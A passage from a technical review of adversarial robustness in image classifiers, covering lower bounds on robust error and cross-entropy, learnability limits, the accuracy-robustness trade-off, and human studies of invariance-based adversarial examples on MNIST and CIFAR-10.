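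The triangle case can't occur in l_∞, because l_∞ balls are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and such boxes all share a point if every pair of them overlaps. Randomness can still help, for example when five points form a ring and each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can be robust at no more than two of the five points, but tossing a fair coin between the two classes wherever balls overlap gives a robust accuracy of 1/2.

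With two classes, randomness never helps and the best deterministic classifier is easy to find, but with three or more, finding it is NP-hard. The linear program avoids that difficulty, but the number of hyperedges grows very quickly. For the CIFAR-10 training set with an l_2 radius of 4, Dai and colleagues needed 188 seconds to compute the bound from pairs alone and almost three hours to include triples. With sets of four, the computation did not finish within a day.

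Leaving out the larger hyperedges removes constraints, so it gives a lower bound on the optimal loss. To see how far this bound could be from the true value, Dai and colleagues also computed an upper bound. They put the points in random order and kept each point that came before all of its neighbours, which gives a set of points without conflicts. At small radii the two bounds almost coincide, so pairs are enough in practice. At radius 4 on CIFAR-10, larger hyperedges were about a hundred times as numerous as pairs, but including them did not noticeably change the lower bound. The upper bound becomes loose from a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

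### How far trained networks fall short

At the usual l_∞ radius of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 conflict graph has no lines, so the best robust accuracy is 100%. Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar result for pairs of classes, using 2,000 training images per class from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error under l_∞ attack was zero up to a radius of about 0.2. At a radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing.

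Conflicts therefore matter mostly at radii well above benchmark radii. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* presents non-zero optimal errors on four datasets as evidence that complete accuracy is impossible in adversarial settings, even on a training set. This is true only if the radius is large enough to create conflicts or if identical images have different labels.

Dai and colleagues varied the l_2 radius over a wide range. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class is between 4.3 and 7.1 on MNIST, depending on the class, and between 8.2 and 10.9 on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the lowest possible robust error for a three-class problem with the digits 1, 4 and 7.

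| l_2 radius | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 10.98% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% | 21.81% |
| 4 | 40.83% | – | 39.87% |

The error is higher on the full training set than on the smaller sample because a larger sample generally contains more conflicts. The best classifier for a sample can adapt to it, so on average its error on that sample is no higher than the lowest error possible on the distribution. Figures from a finite dataset therefore tend to be too optimistic about the distribution, as measured separations do, for the same reason.

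Trained networks do much worse than these limits. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a large network on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), with 1,000 images each, and measured its robust error on the same images. At one radius where the optimal error is close to zero, the network's error was still about 0.6, only slightly below the 0.67 of a classifier that always gives the same answer. The gap between the network's error and the optimal error was much larger than with two classes, which suggests that robust training has more difficulty fitting the data as the number of classes grows.

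They tested two possible explanations. Larger networks helped only at radius 1, the smallest tried, where the optimal error is zero. They also removed the training images that even the optimal classifier can't always get right, in case these were interfering with training. At radius 3, this raised the error over the whole training set from 0.57 to 0.64. Bhagoji and colleagues saw a similar failure with two classes, where adversarial training no longer converged beyond a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. They think this is because so many perturbed images end up close to the boundary.

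Dai and colleagues also compared the optimum with the best certified networks on a public leaderboard, for all ten classes.

| Dataset | l_2 radius | Error of the best certified network | Optimal error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The zero for MNIST at radius 2 must be rounded, because conflicts among the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone force errors on 0.45% of those images. The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because certified errors overstate the true robust error and the optimal classifier only has to handle images it already knows. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a difference of 60 or 80 percentage points.

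### The loss that training minimises

Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy loss* rather than the number of errors, because the number of errors doesn't change smoothly with the network's parameters. The cross-entropy loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Part of the gap might therefore come from comparing networks with an optimum they were not trained to reach.

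Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, computed the lowest possible cross-entropy for two classes. The constraints on q are the same as before, and only the objective changes:

minimise the sum over v of −p_v log q_v

The lowest possible cross-entropy is the *graph entropy*, which information theorists already knew from a coding problem. On the six points with ε = 1, the classifier that reaches it gives the correct labels of 0 and 1.5 a probability of 1/2 each. It gives those of 5 and 6 a probability of 2/3 and that of 6.5 a probability of 1/3, because 5 and 6 both conflict with 6.5. The point 20 has no conflicts, so its label gets a probability of 1. The resulting cross-entropy is 0.55. If the classifier drew its answers at random from these probabilities, its robust error would be 39%, above the minimum of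 33%. If it always chose the likelier label, it would fail on 6.5 and on one of 0 and 1.5, and reach the optimal robust accuracy of 4/6.

A specialized algorithm finds the class probabilities that minimize cross-entropy under attack, taking tens of seconds for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It guesses one probability for each class and checks the guess with a linear program. If the guess is wrong, it splits the data in two and repeats. Robustly trained networks came closer to the optimal cross-entropy than to the optimal error, but a gap remained at larger radii, so the choice of loss explains only part of the shortfall. Training networks on the optimal probabilities instead of the usual labels improved convergence and performance on new images, but only at certain radii.

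García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended these bounds to any number of classes and a wide range of losses. One family of losses connects the error to the cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

The loss equals 1 − q, the probability of a wrong answer, when α = 0, and approaches −log q as α approaches 1. The constraints on overlapping balls are the same for every α. Since the loss never decreases as α grows, the lowest possible error is a lower bound on the cross-entropy, but a loose one. For example, when an adversary can make three equally common classes indistinguishable, the lowest error is 0.67 and the lowest cross-entropy is log 3, or about 1.10.

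García Trillos and García Trillos tested the method on 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. As in Dai and colleagues' experiments, allowing sets of three overlapping balls rather than only pairs made little difference at small radii. In l_∞ the bound rises in steps, because the distances between images cluster around certain values. At large l_∞ radii their solver didn't converge for the cross-entropy, but a value of α between 0 and 1 gave a usable bound, still tighter than the one from the error.

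### Robust classifiers that exist but can't be learned

At the large radii in Dai and colleagues' experiments, networks fail to fit even their training images. At the usual radii, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted its CIFAR-10 training images well but was far less robust on new ones. The optimal classifier from the linear program doesn't help with this gap, because it is defined only inside the balls around known images. It shows that a perfect classifier exists for those images, but not that a limited amount of data is enough to learn one for new images.

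The normal distributions from earlier show how large the difference can be. Suppose each input has 3,072 values with standard deviation 1, and their means are unknown, typically about 0.1 in size and positive or negative at random. The adversary can change each value by up to 0.08. A learner who knows the means exactly can reach a robust error of about 0.4%. Bhagoji and colleagues derived the lowest error any learner can achieve from n examples. With ten examples, the lowest ordinary error is about 5%, and the lowest robust error is above 47%. An ordinary classifier can be accurate by combining weak, uncertain evidence from thousands of values. But a robust classifier can use a value only if its estimated mean exceeds 0.08 in size, and after ten examples fewer than one in a hundred does.

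Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, take this to its extreme. They prove that for any number n of training examples there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

1. For every problem in the family, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.
2. A learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on every problem in the family.
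3. Every learning algorithm, averaged over the family, has a robust accuracy below 51%.

In one construction, every value of an input except the last is +1 or −1 at random. A hidden rule, chosen at random from all possible rules, gives each combination of these values a label. The last value is a tiny number that is positive for one label and negative for the other. Without an adversary, the sign of the last value is enough to classify every input correctly. A robust classifier can instead round the other values to +1 or −1 and look up their label under the hidden rule, which works as long as each value changes by less than 1.

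The adversary needs only a tiny change to set the last value to zero. The learner then needs the hidden rule, and for a combination that wasn't in the training data, it can only guess between the two labels. With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 values per input are enough to leave most combinations unseen. The first 22 values have about 4.2 million combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The linear program still gives a best robust accuracy of 100% at any radius below 1, because the conflict graph has no edges at those radii, however many points you sample.

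Prach and Lampert show that a number of training examples exponential in the input dimension d is enough for high robust accuracy. If some classifier is robust at an l_∞ radius of δ and all values lie between 0 and 1, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough for an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius δ/2. The learner can give each input the label of the nearest training example. This works because nearly every new input has a training example within δ, and inputs of a different class are at least 2δ away. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, δ is 16/255, and the number of images given by the formula has about 3,700 digits.

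Real images are easier than the random rule because nearby combinations of pixel values usually have related labels. Prach and Lampert therefore also ran experiments, mostly with networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs and with a small l_2 radius of 36/255. These networks could fit the training images robustly and classify new images accurately without robustness, so the architecture did not prevent either. But they failed to classify new images robustly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably raised robust accuracy.

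They also found a counterpart to the tiny last value in images. Images vary so little in some directions of the input space that a robust classifier can't use them, yet a network given only those directions can still classify images accurately. An ordinarily trained network can rely on this information, but a robustly trained one has to learn from what remains, which takes more examples.

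## What a constant label across the ball assumes about the data

All the limits so far are based on the rule that a classifier is wrong if it gives any input in a ball a label other than the centre's. Some researchers blame this rule for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

1. Under the standard objective, a classifier must give every input in the ball the label of the centre.
2. The true classifier does this only if the true label stays constant inside the balls around data points.
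3. Where classes meet or overlap, the true label changes inside such balls.
4. The best classifier under the standard objective is therefore not the true one.

Here the true classifier is the true labelling, or the Bayes classifier if labels are uncertain. Step 1 is a definition. Step 3 is a claim about data, which Yang and colleagues answer by measuring image datasets and finding the classes too far apart for the label to change within the usual radii. But they measured samples, in which classes can look separate even if they overlap in the underlying distribution. Step 2 depends on how you measure error, and step 4 doesn't always follow from the others.

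### Constant labels and constant probabilities

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, work out what has to stay constant. Their condition for classification is *label invariance*, which means that the likeliest label is the same at every input in the ball:

argmax over y of p(y | x′) = argmax over y of p(y | x), for every x′ in B(x, ε)

If the most likely label is constant across the ball around every data point, the Bayes classifier has the lowest robust error of any classifier. An adversary can't change its answer within a ball, so its robust error equals its ordinary error. No classifier has a lower ordinary error, and a classifier's robust error is never below its ordinary error.

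Label invariance allows the class probabilities to vary across the ball. For example, 90% of people might call one photograph a cat, while only 60% say the same of a neighbouring photograph. This difference doesn't affect robust error, because "cat" is the most likely label for both, but it does affect the cross-entropy loss used to train networks, which depends on the probability the network assigns. The true probabilities are optimal under a robust version of that loss only if the whole distribution p(y | x′) is constant across the ball. Step 2 therefore has a weak form, about labels, and a strong form, about probabilities.

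### When the true classifier is still the best

The true classifier can have the lowest possible robust error even if the true label changes inside some balls. In the number line example, class A lies below 0.50, class B starts at 0.50 and the radius is 0.05. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true classifier fails on every input within 0.05 of the boundary, so its robust error is 10%. No other classifier does better, because the ball around each A input between 0.40 and 0.50 touches the ball around the B input 0.10 above it, and any classifier fails on at least one of the two.

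Now suppose inputs are three times as dense below 0.50 as above it. The true classifier's robust error is still 10%, but a threshold at 0.55 has a robust error of 5%, all from Bs between 0.50 and 0.60. It also mislabels the Bs between 0.50 and 0.55 without an attack, so its ordinary error is 2.5%. Step 4 holds in this case because misclassifying some of the rarer class near the boundary lowers the robust error.

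Step 4 can also hold if there are many boundaries close together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an example of this, alongside a formula that splits robust error in two:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of data points that the classifier labels correctly but an adversary can push across its decision boundary. In the example, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive, so every input is within ε of the other class.

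| Classifier | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier that labels every input correctly misclassifies every input under attack, while a constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2. This is the lowest possible, because each input in a negative stripe has a different label from the input a distance ε further on, and no classifier can be robustly correct on both. As Raghunathan and colleagues point out, any classifier that is constant on every ball in this example is constant on the whole line.

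Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES, the variant of adversarial training from earlier, to balance the two kinds of error. Let f(x) be a score that is positive if the classifier predicts the positive class, let y be +1 or −1, and let φ be a loss that falls as its argument grows. TRADES then solves:

minimise over f the average of ( φ( f(x) y ) + the maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ ) )

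The first term is small when the score agrees with the label, and the second is small when the scores at x and x′ have the same sign. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a very small λ to the constant one. So λ sets the balance between the two errors, but no value of λ gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

The example depends on how narrow the stripes are. If they have width w, the true classifier is not robust within ε of each boundary, so its robust error is about 2ε/w. This equals the constant classifier's 1/2 when w = 4ε. With wider stripes, the true classifier is the most robust one, by the same pairing of inputs across each boundary as before. For the constant classifier to be more robust on images at the usual radius, the label would have to switch back and forth within 32 brightness steps of 1/255. The closest differently labelled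 images in CIFAR-10 are 54 steps apart, which is a good reason to doubt that the striped example describes images, although the 54 steps come from a sample.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution that is harder to dismiss. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

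x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent normal values with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of any one of the other features gives it only 51% of the time. But the average of these features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If an adversary can change every feature by 0.06, or 2η, the average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The adversary can't change the sign of x₁ because that would take a change of 1.

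Tsipras and colleagues prove that this happens to every accurate classifier. If the ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then at any l_∞ radius of at least 2η:

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

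The proof starts from inputs whose x₁ is wrong, which make up a share 1 − p of the data, so a classifier with error δ mislabels at most a fraction δ/(1 − p) of them. For inputs whose x₁ is right, the adversary can shift the weak features by 2η towards the other class. The shifted inputs then have exactly the distribution of inputs from the other class whose x₁ is wrong. To classify the shifted inputs correctly, the classifier has to give them the label that would be a mistake on those other inputs, which it does for at most a fraction δ/(1 − p). Since inputs whose x₁ is right are a share p of the data, they contribute at most pδ/(1 − p) to robust accuracy. The remaining inputs can't raise this total, because getting them right under attack requires mistakes on inputs whose x₁ is right, and those mistakes use up more of the error δ and add less robust accuracy.

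With the numbers above, the attack lowers the true probability of a typical input's original class from almost 1 to less than one in a million. The classifier is then right to predict the other class, and this counts as a mistake only if robustness requires a constant label across the ball. Tsipras and colleagues note that even the Bayes classifier is not robust here, so more training data would not remove the trade-off.

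### Whether real data look like this

Yang and colleagues reply, as described earlier, that real classes don't overlap like this, and that the bound needs a radius of at least 2η, whereas the usual radii for images are far smaller than the distances between classes. But the 2η in the theorem is a distance between class averages, and Yang and colleagues measured distances between individual images. In the construction, with the numbers above, two random inputs of opposite classes have a chance of about 10^−11,700 of lying within 2ε of each other in all the weak features. A sample of 50,000 inputs would easily pass the separation test, and a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on it, yet the theorem would still hold for the distribution. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out that real images come from a distribution of this kind.

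Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) make a better argument in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so a person is a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and no trade-off should remain with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. In their construction, such a person would be the classifier that uses only x₁, which is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Human robustness therefore doesn't show whether a robust classifier could match the best ordinary accuracy.

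Varying the amount of training data gives some evidence about whether the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy comes from the distribution itself or from having too few examples, since only the second kind would shrink as the data grow. In their 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues cut the training set by factors of up to 40 and trained networks with and without adversarial training, at l_∞ radii from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in ordinary accuracy between the two kinds of training shrank as the training set grew. On the full training set, ordinary training gave 95.2% ordinary and 3.5% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 87.3% and 45.8%. The adversarially trained network was nevertheless 100% accurate and robust on its training images.

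They also report results for *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary network labels extra unlabelled images and a second network then trains adversarially on all the images. This gave 89.7% ordinary and 62.5% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than with adversarial training alone, as the finite-data explanation predicts, but ordinary accuracy is still 5.5 points below the ordinary network's. The claim that enough data would close this gap completely is an extrapolation.

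Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, especially on MNIST: adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few examples and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to poor optimisation, because the drop disappeared when they used a different initialisation. They also found that adversarial training could help slightly on CIFAR-10 when they kept only one image in 500. The two sets of results are compatible if the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks.

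Raghunathan and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the best predictor is perfectly robust but adversarial training can still reduce accuracy. Inputs are almost always whole numbers, with a few lying slightly to either side, and the output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus noise. A straight line fits the whole numbers well. A robust predictor has to be flat around each of them, which makes it a staircase. With 40 training examples, the staircase predicts poorly at whole numbers missing from the training data, and the straight line is more accurate. With 25,000 examples, the staircase is more accurate. So a loss of accuracy after robust training doesn't show that the true label changes anywhere inside the balls.

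### When the true probabilities are not optimal

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the trade-off on the strong form of step 2. Write p_d(y | x) for the true probability of label y at input x, and p_θ(y | x) for the network's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how badly the probabilities q predict outcomes that follow p, and it is zero only if the two are equal. Pang and colleagues compare two errors:

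standard robust error = average over x of ( the maximum over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x′) ) )

self-consistent robust error = average over x of ( the maximum over x′ in B(x) of KL( p_d(y | x′) ‖ p_θ(y | x′) ) )

Both versions of the error use the network's probabilities at the perturbed input, but the standard version compares them with the true probabilities at the centre of the ball, while the self-consistent version uses the true probabilities at the perturbed input. A network whose probabilities equal the true ones everywhere has zero self-consistent error. Its standard error is still positive if the true probabilities vary inside the balls, and another network may have a lower standard error.

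Suppose the two cat photographs are equally common and lie in each other's balls, and their true probabilities of "cat" are 0.9 and 0.6. The network with the lowest standard robust error gives both photographs a probability of 0.75. It still chooses "cat" for both, which is the more likely answer, but both probabilities are wrong.

Pang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with a single number as input, two classes and balls of radius 1. They trained a small network on 60,000 examples until it converged. The learned probabilities did not converge to the true ones under the standard robust error, but they did under the self-consistent error, apart from a small gap that Pang and colleagues attribute to the size of the network.

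They also bounded the difference between the two errors. Replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a measure D that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the l_2 distance between two lists of probabilities, and define:

C = average over x of ( the maximum over x′ in B(x) of D( p_d(y | x), p_d(y | x′) ) )

Then

| standard error − C | ≤ self-consistent error ≤ standard error + C

The constant C depends only on the data and the radius. It measures how much the true probabilities change inside the balls, and it is zero if the strong form of the condition holds. The two errors never differ by more than C. By the left-hand inequality, a network with zero standard error has a self-consistent error of at least C, so training too well on the standard objective moves the network away from the true probabilities. For the photographs, with the difference in the probability of "cat" as the distance,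 C is 0.3. The true probabilities have a standard error of 0.3, while the network that outputs 0.75 has a standard error of only 0.15.

In the toy problem, C was about 0.12 for the l_2 distance. When Pang and colleagues trained on the standard error, both errors fell for roughly the first 100 steps. Once the standard error reached about 0.12, it kept falling while the self-consistent error began to rise. They suggest this may explain why robust networks overfit when trained too long, though they don't call it conclusive.

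The diagnosis concerns the training loss, not the usual benchmark. Pang and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to assume the most likely label is constant within the ball. Under that assumption, the two errors agree when you count only right and wrong answers. Pang and colleagues therefore evaluate their networks by ordinary robust accuracy. They also can't compute C for real images.

Pang and colleagues' experiments support the diagnosis only weakly. They kept the standard objective but replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the squared l_2 distance, to which a version of the bound applies. For a small network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.50%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 49.14% to 49.44%. For the largest network, trained with a million generated images, ordinary accuracy rose from 86.94% to 88.57% and robust accuracy from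 63.58% to 63.74%. These gains are useful but leave most of the trade-off in place, and Pang and colleagues expect some of it to remain as long as training data are limited.

### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun treat robust training as learning an altered distribution, the *convolution* of the data distribution with the ball. Each data point spreads its label evenly over its ball, and an input in several balls receives a mixture of their labels. The altered distribution has a Bayes error at least as high as the original, because averaging over neighbours can mix classes but never separates them. On two toy datasets with two-dimensional inputs, convolution with an l_∞ ball of radius 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%.

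This gives a valid limit on robustness. If a classifier is right everywhere in a ball, it is also right at a random input from that ball. Any classifier's robust error is therefore at least its ordinary error on the altered distribution, which is at least that distribution's Bayes error. But Zhang and Sun wanted a tighter limit, which they compute for images as follows.

1. Estimate how densely each class fills the input space, using *kernel density estimation*, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds up the bumps.
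2. Spread each class's density over the ball to get the altered distribution.
3. Give every input its likeliest label under the altered distribution, and count all inputs within one radius of a place where this label changes as errors.
4. For the remaining inputs, count the Bayes error of the altered distribution.

For CIFAR-10 the total error is 32.51%, so certified robust accuracy can be at most 67.49%. This ceiling is for an l_∞ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, though the abstract doesn't give the radius. Zhang and Sun trained a network that reached 60.12% certified accuracy at this radius, and the best earlier result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023. They conclude that the overlap between classes explains why progress on certified training has been slow.

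Networks have since exceeded this ceiling at a much larger radius. The best network in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table has a measured robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, and another has 73.71%. A classifier robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

Zhang and Sun derive their ceiling on certified accuracy for every possible classifier, whether or not anyone can certify it. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, but for the best network to be consistent with the ceiling, AutoAttack, searching within 8/255, must have missed adversarial examples within 2/255 on at least 779 of the 10,000 test images. Chance in the choice of test images can't explain the difference either, since the standard error of the 75.28% is about 0.4 points.

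Certified results had come close to the ceiling by 2019. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used *randomized smoothing*, which adds random normal noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, the answer can't change within an l_2 radius of

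R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice the guarantee holds with high probability, because the two probabilities are estimates from samples. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.96 and p_B = 0.04, the radius is 0.438. That is just enough to cover the l_∞ ball of radius 2/255, whose corners are at an l_2 distance of 0.435. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 81% of test images at an l_2 radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. Their best figure at 0.435 lies somewhere in between, and a straight line between the two points gives about 68%.

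### Why the ceiling is too low

Zhang and Sun's formula isn't a true upper limit on robust accuracy, even when the distribution is known exactly. On the number line where inputs are three times as dense below 0.50 as above it, with a radius of 0.05, the most likely label under the altered distribution changes at 0.525. The formula therefore counts all inputs between 0.475 and 0.575 as errors. Adding the Bayes error outside that interval brings the total to 8.0%, which gives an upper limit of 92.0%. But the classifier with its threshold at 0.55 has a robust accuracy of 95%. The formula is wrong because it assumes the decision boundary is where both labels are equally likely under the altered distribution, while the most robust classifier can have its boundary elsewhere.

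For images, the distribution is not known either, so the ceiling depends on estimated densities. With a few thousand images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the bumps in the density estimates have to be wide to cover new images of the same class, but then they also reach images of other classes. The nearest-neighbour test by Park and colleagues showed that distance alone separates the CIFAR-10 classes badly. Much of the overlap the method finds could therefore come from the width of the bumps.

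The optimal losses computed on samples put the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images at 100% for this radius, but they miss any overlap that the sample is too sparse to show. Zhang and Sun's method, by contrast, fills in everything between the known images and probably adds overlap that doesn't exist. Neither calculation gives the true limit for the distribution, but the measured 75.28% is strong evidence that the limit is above 67.49%, even at the larger radius.

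Zhang and Sun reply to Yang and colleagues that some overlap is unavoidable because photographs lose information. They cite a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which people disagreed on the label of more than a third of the images. This is good evidence that the Bayes error isn't zero, but it doesn't support a ceiling as low as 67.49%. If nine people in ten call a picture a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" throughout the ball around it is right nine times in ten. Zhang and Sun themselves estimate the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at only 3.1% to 5.2%.

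Zhang and Sun also prove a stricter bound, under which a classifier is never robust at an input whose label is uncertain. For the relabelled images, this bound would put robust accuracy below two thirds even at a radius of zero. Robust accuracy at that radius is the same as ordinary accuracy, and ordinary networks reach 95%. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy can exceed this bound, because researchers usually compute it by comparing a network's answers only with the label at the centre of the ball.

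When they also required the network to match the labels of the other examples in the ball, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. On one of the toy datasets, where the classes overlap and a large test sample puts differently labelled points into almost every ball, it fell from 84.24% to less than one in ten million. They take these drops as a sign that the robustness requirement may need rethinking.

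## Small perturbations that change what people see

The closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are 54 brightness steps apart, but a class boundary can still run through the balls around them. A picture that people would call a dog may lie within eight steps of a horse photograph, even if no dataset contains it. To find out, researchers have to perturb images and ask people what they see.

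### Classifiers that miss a real change

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In an *invariance-based adversarial example*, the perturbation changes what people see and the classifier's output stays the same. Write h for the classifier and c(x) for the class that people see in x. For a correctly classified input x, an input x* is an invariance-based example at radius ε if

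‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, h(x*) = h(x) and c(x*) ≠ c(x)

and people still see some class in x*. Under constant-in-the-ball robustness the classifier's answer at x* counts as correct, and under exact-in-the-ball robustness it counts as an error.

Suppose a classifier for MNIST handwritten digits first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. It will be very robust in the l_∞ norm, because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1 and a moderate change doesn't move them past 0.5. But an adversary can make a 1 look like a 4 by drawing extra strokes at a brightness of 0.45. Rounding erases these strokes, so the classifier still classifies the image as a 1.

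To test this on real classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues wrote an attack that doesn't itself use a classifier. For a given test digit, it slightly rotates and shifts the training digits of other classes to find the closest one, then moves the test digit towards it as far as the radius allows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by largely the same group, added a larger radius and examples that one of the researchers made by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original one.

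| Perturbation | Share of images whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l_0, automatic | 55% |
| l_∞, radius 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l_∞, radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_∞, radius 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l_∞, radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The l_0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, and the successful l_0 attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The raters were reliable, since all of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

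The closest differently labelled training digits in MNIST are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them don't overlap, and a classifier can be perfectly robust on the dataset at that radius. Yet people changed the labels they gave to at least a fifth of the perturbed digits. Class boundaries can therefore lie inside the ε-balls around a dataset's inputs even when all differently labelled inputs are more than 2ε apart.

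Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often trained classifiers gave the new label on the images where people had switched labels. The table compares an ordinary network, a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3, and Binary-ABS, a robust model that works on digits rounded to black and white.

| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99% | 99% | 99% |
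| l_0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| l_∞, radius 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| l_∞, radius 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

On every kind of perturbed image, the robust models agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The 56% and 16% come from perturbations larger than, or different from, those the adversarially trained network was trained on, so only its 0% at radius 0.3 is a failure within its own ball. Each percentage rests on a few dozen images at most. The researchers also trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse than an ordinary one on images perturbed by 0.3 or more. By contrast, robustness to ordinary attacks mostly disappears just outside the training radius.

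A proof of robustness can be mathematically correct and still guarantee the wrong answer on many of the images it covers. One published network was certified to give the test label throughout the l_∞ ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of MNIST test digits. On the 100 automatic examples at that radius, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time and the raters' label 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched the raters' label 12% of the time. Its agreement with the raters follows almost directly from the first table, because a classifier that always keeps the original label agrees with people only when they keep it too, and they did so on 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

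### Why such classifiers still do well on test images

A classifier that ignores real changes of class ought to make mistakes on ordinary data as well. Tramèr and colleagues explain why it need not with a small model. Leaving out some weak features and a little label noise, it is:

z = +1 or −1 with equal probability

x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

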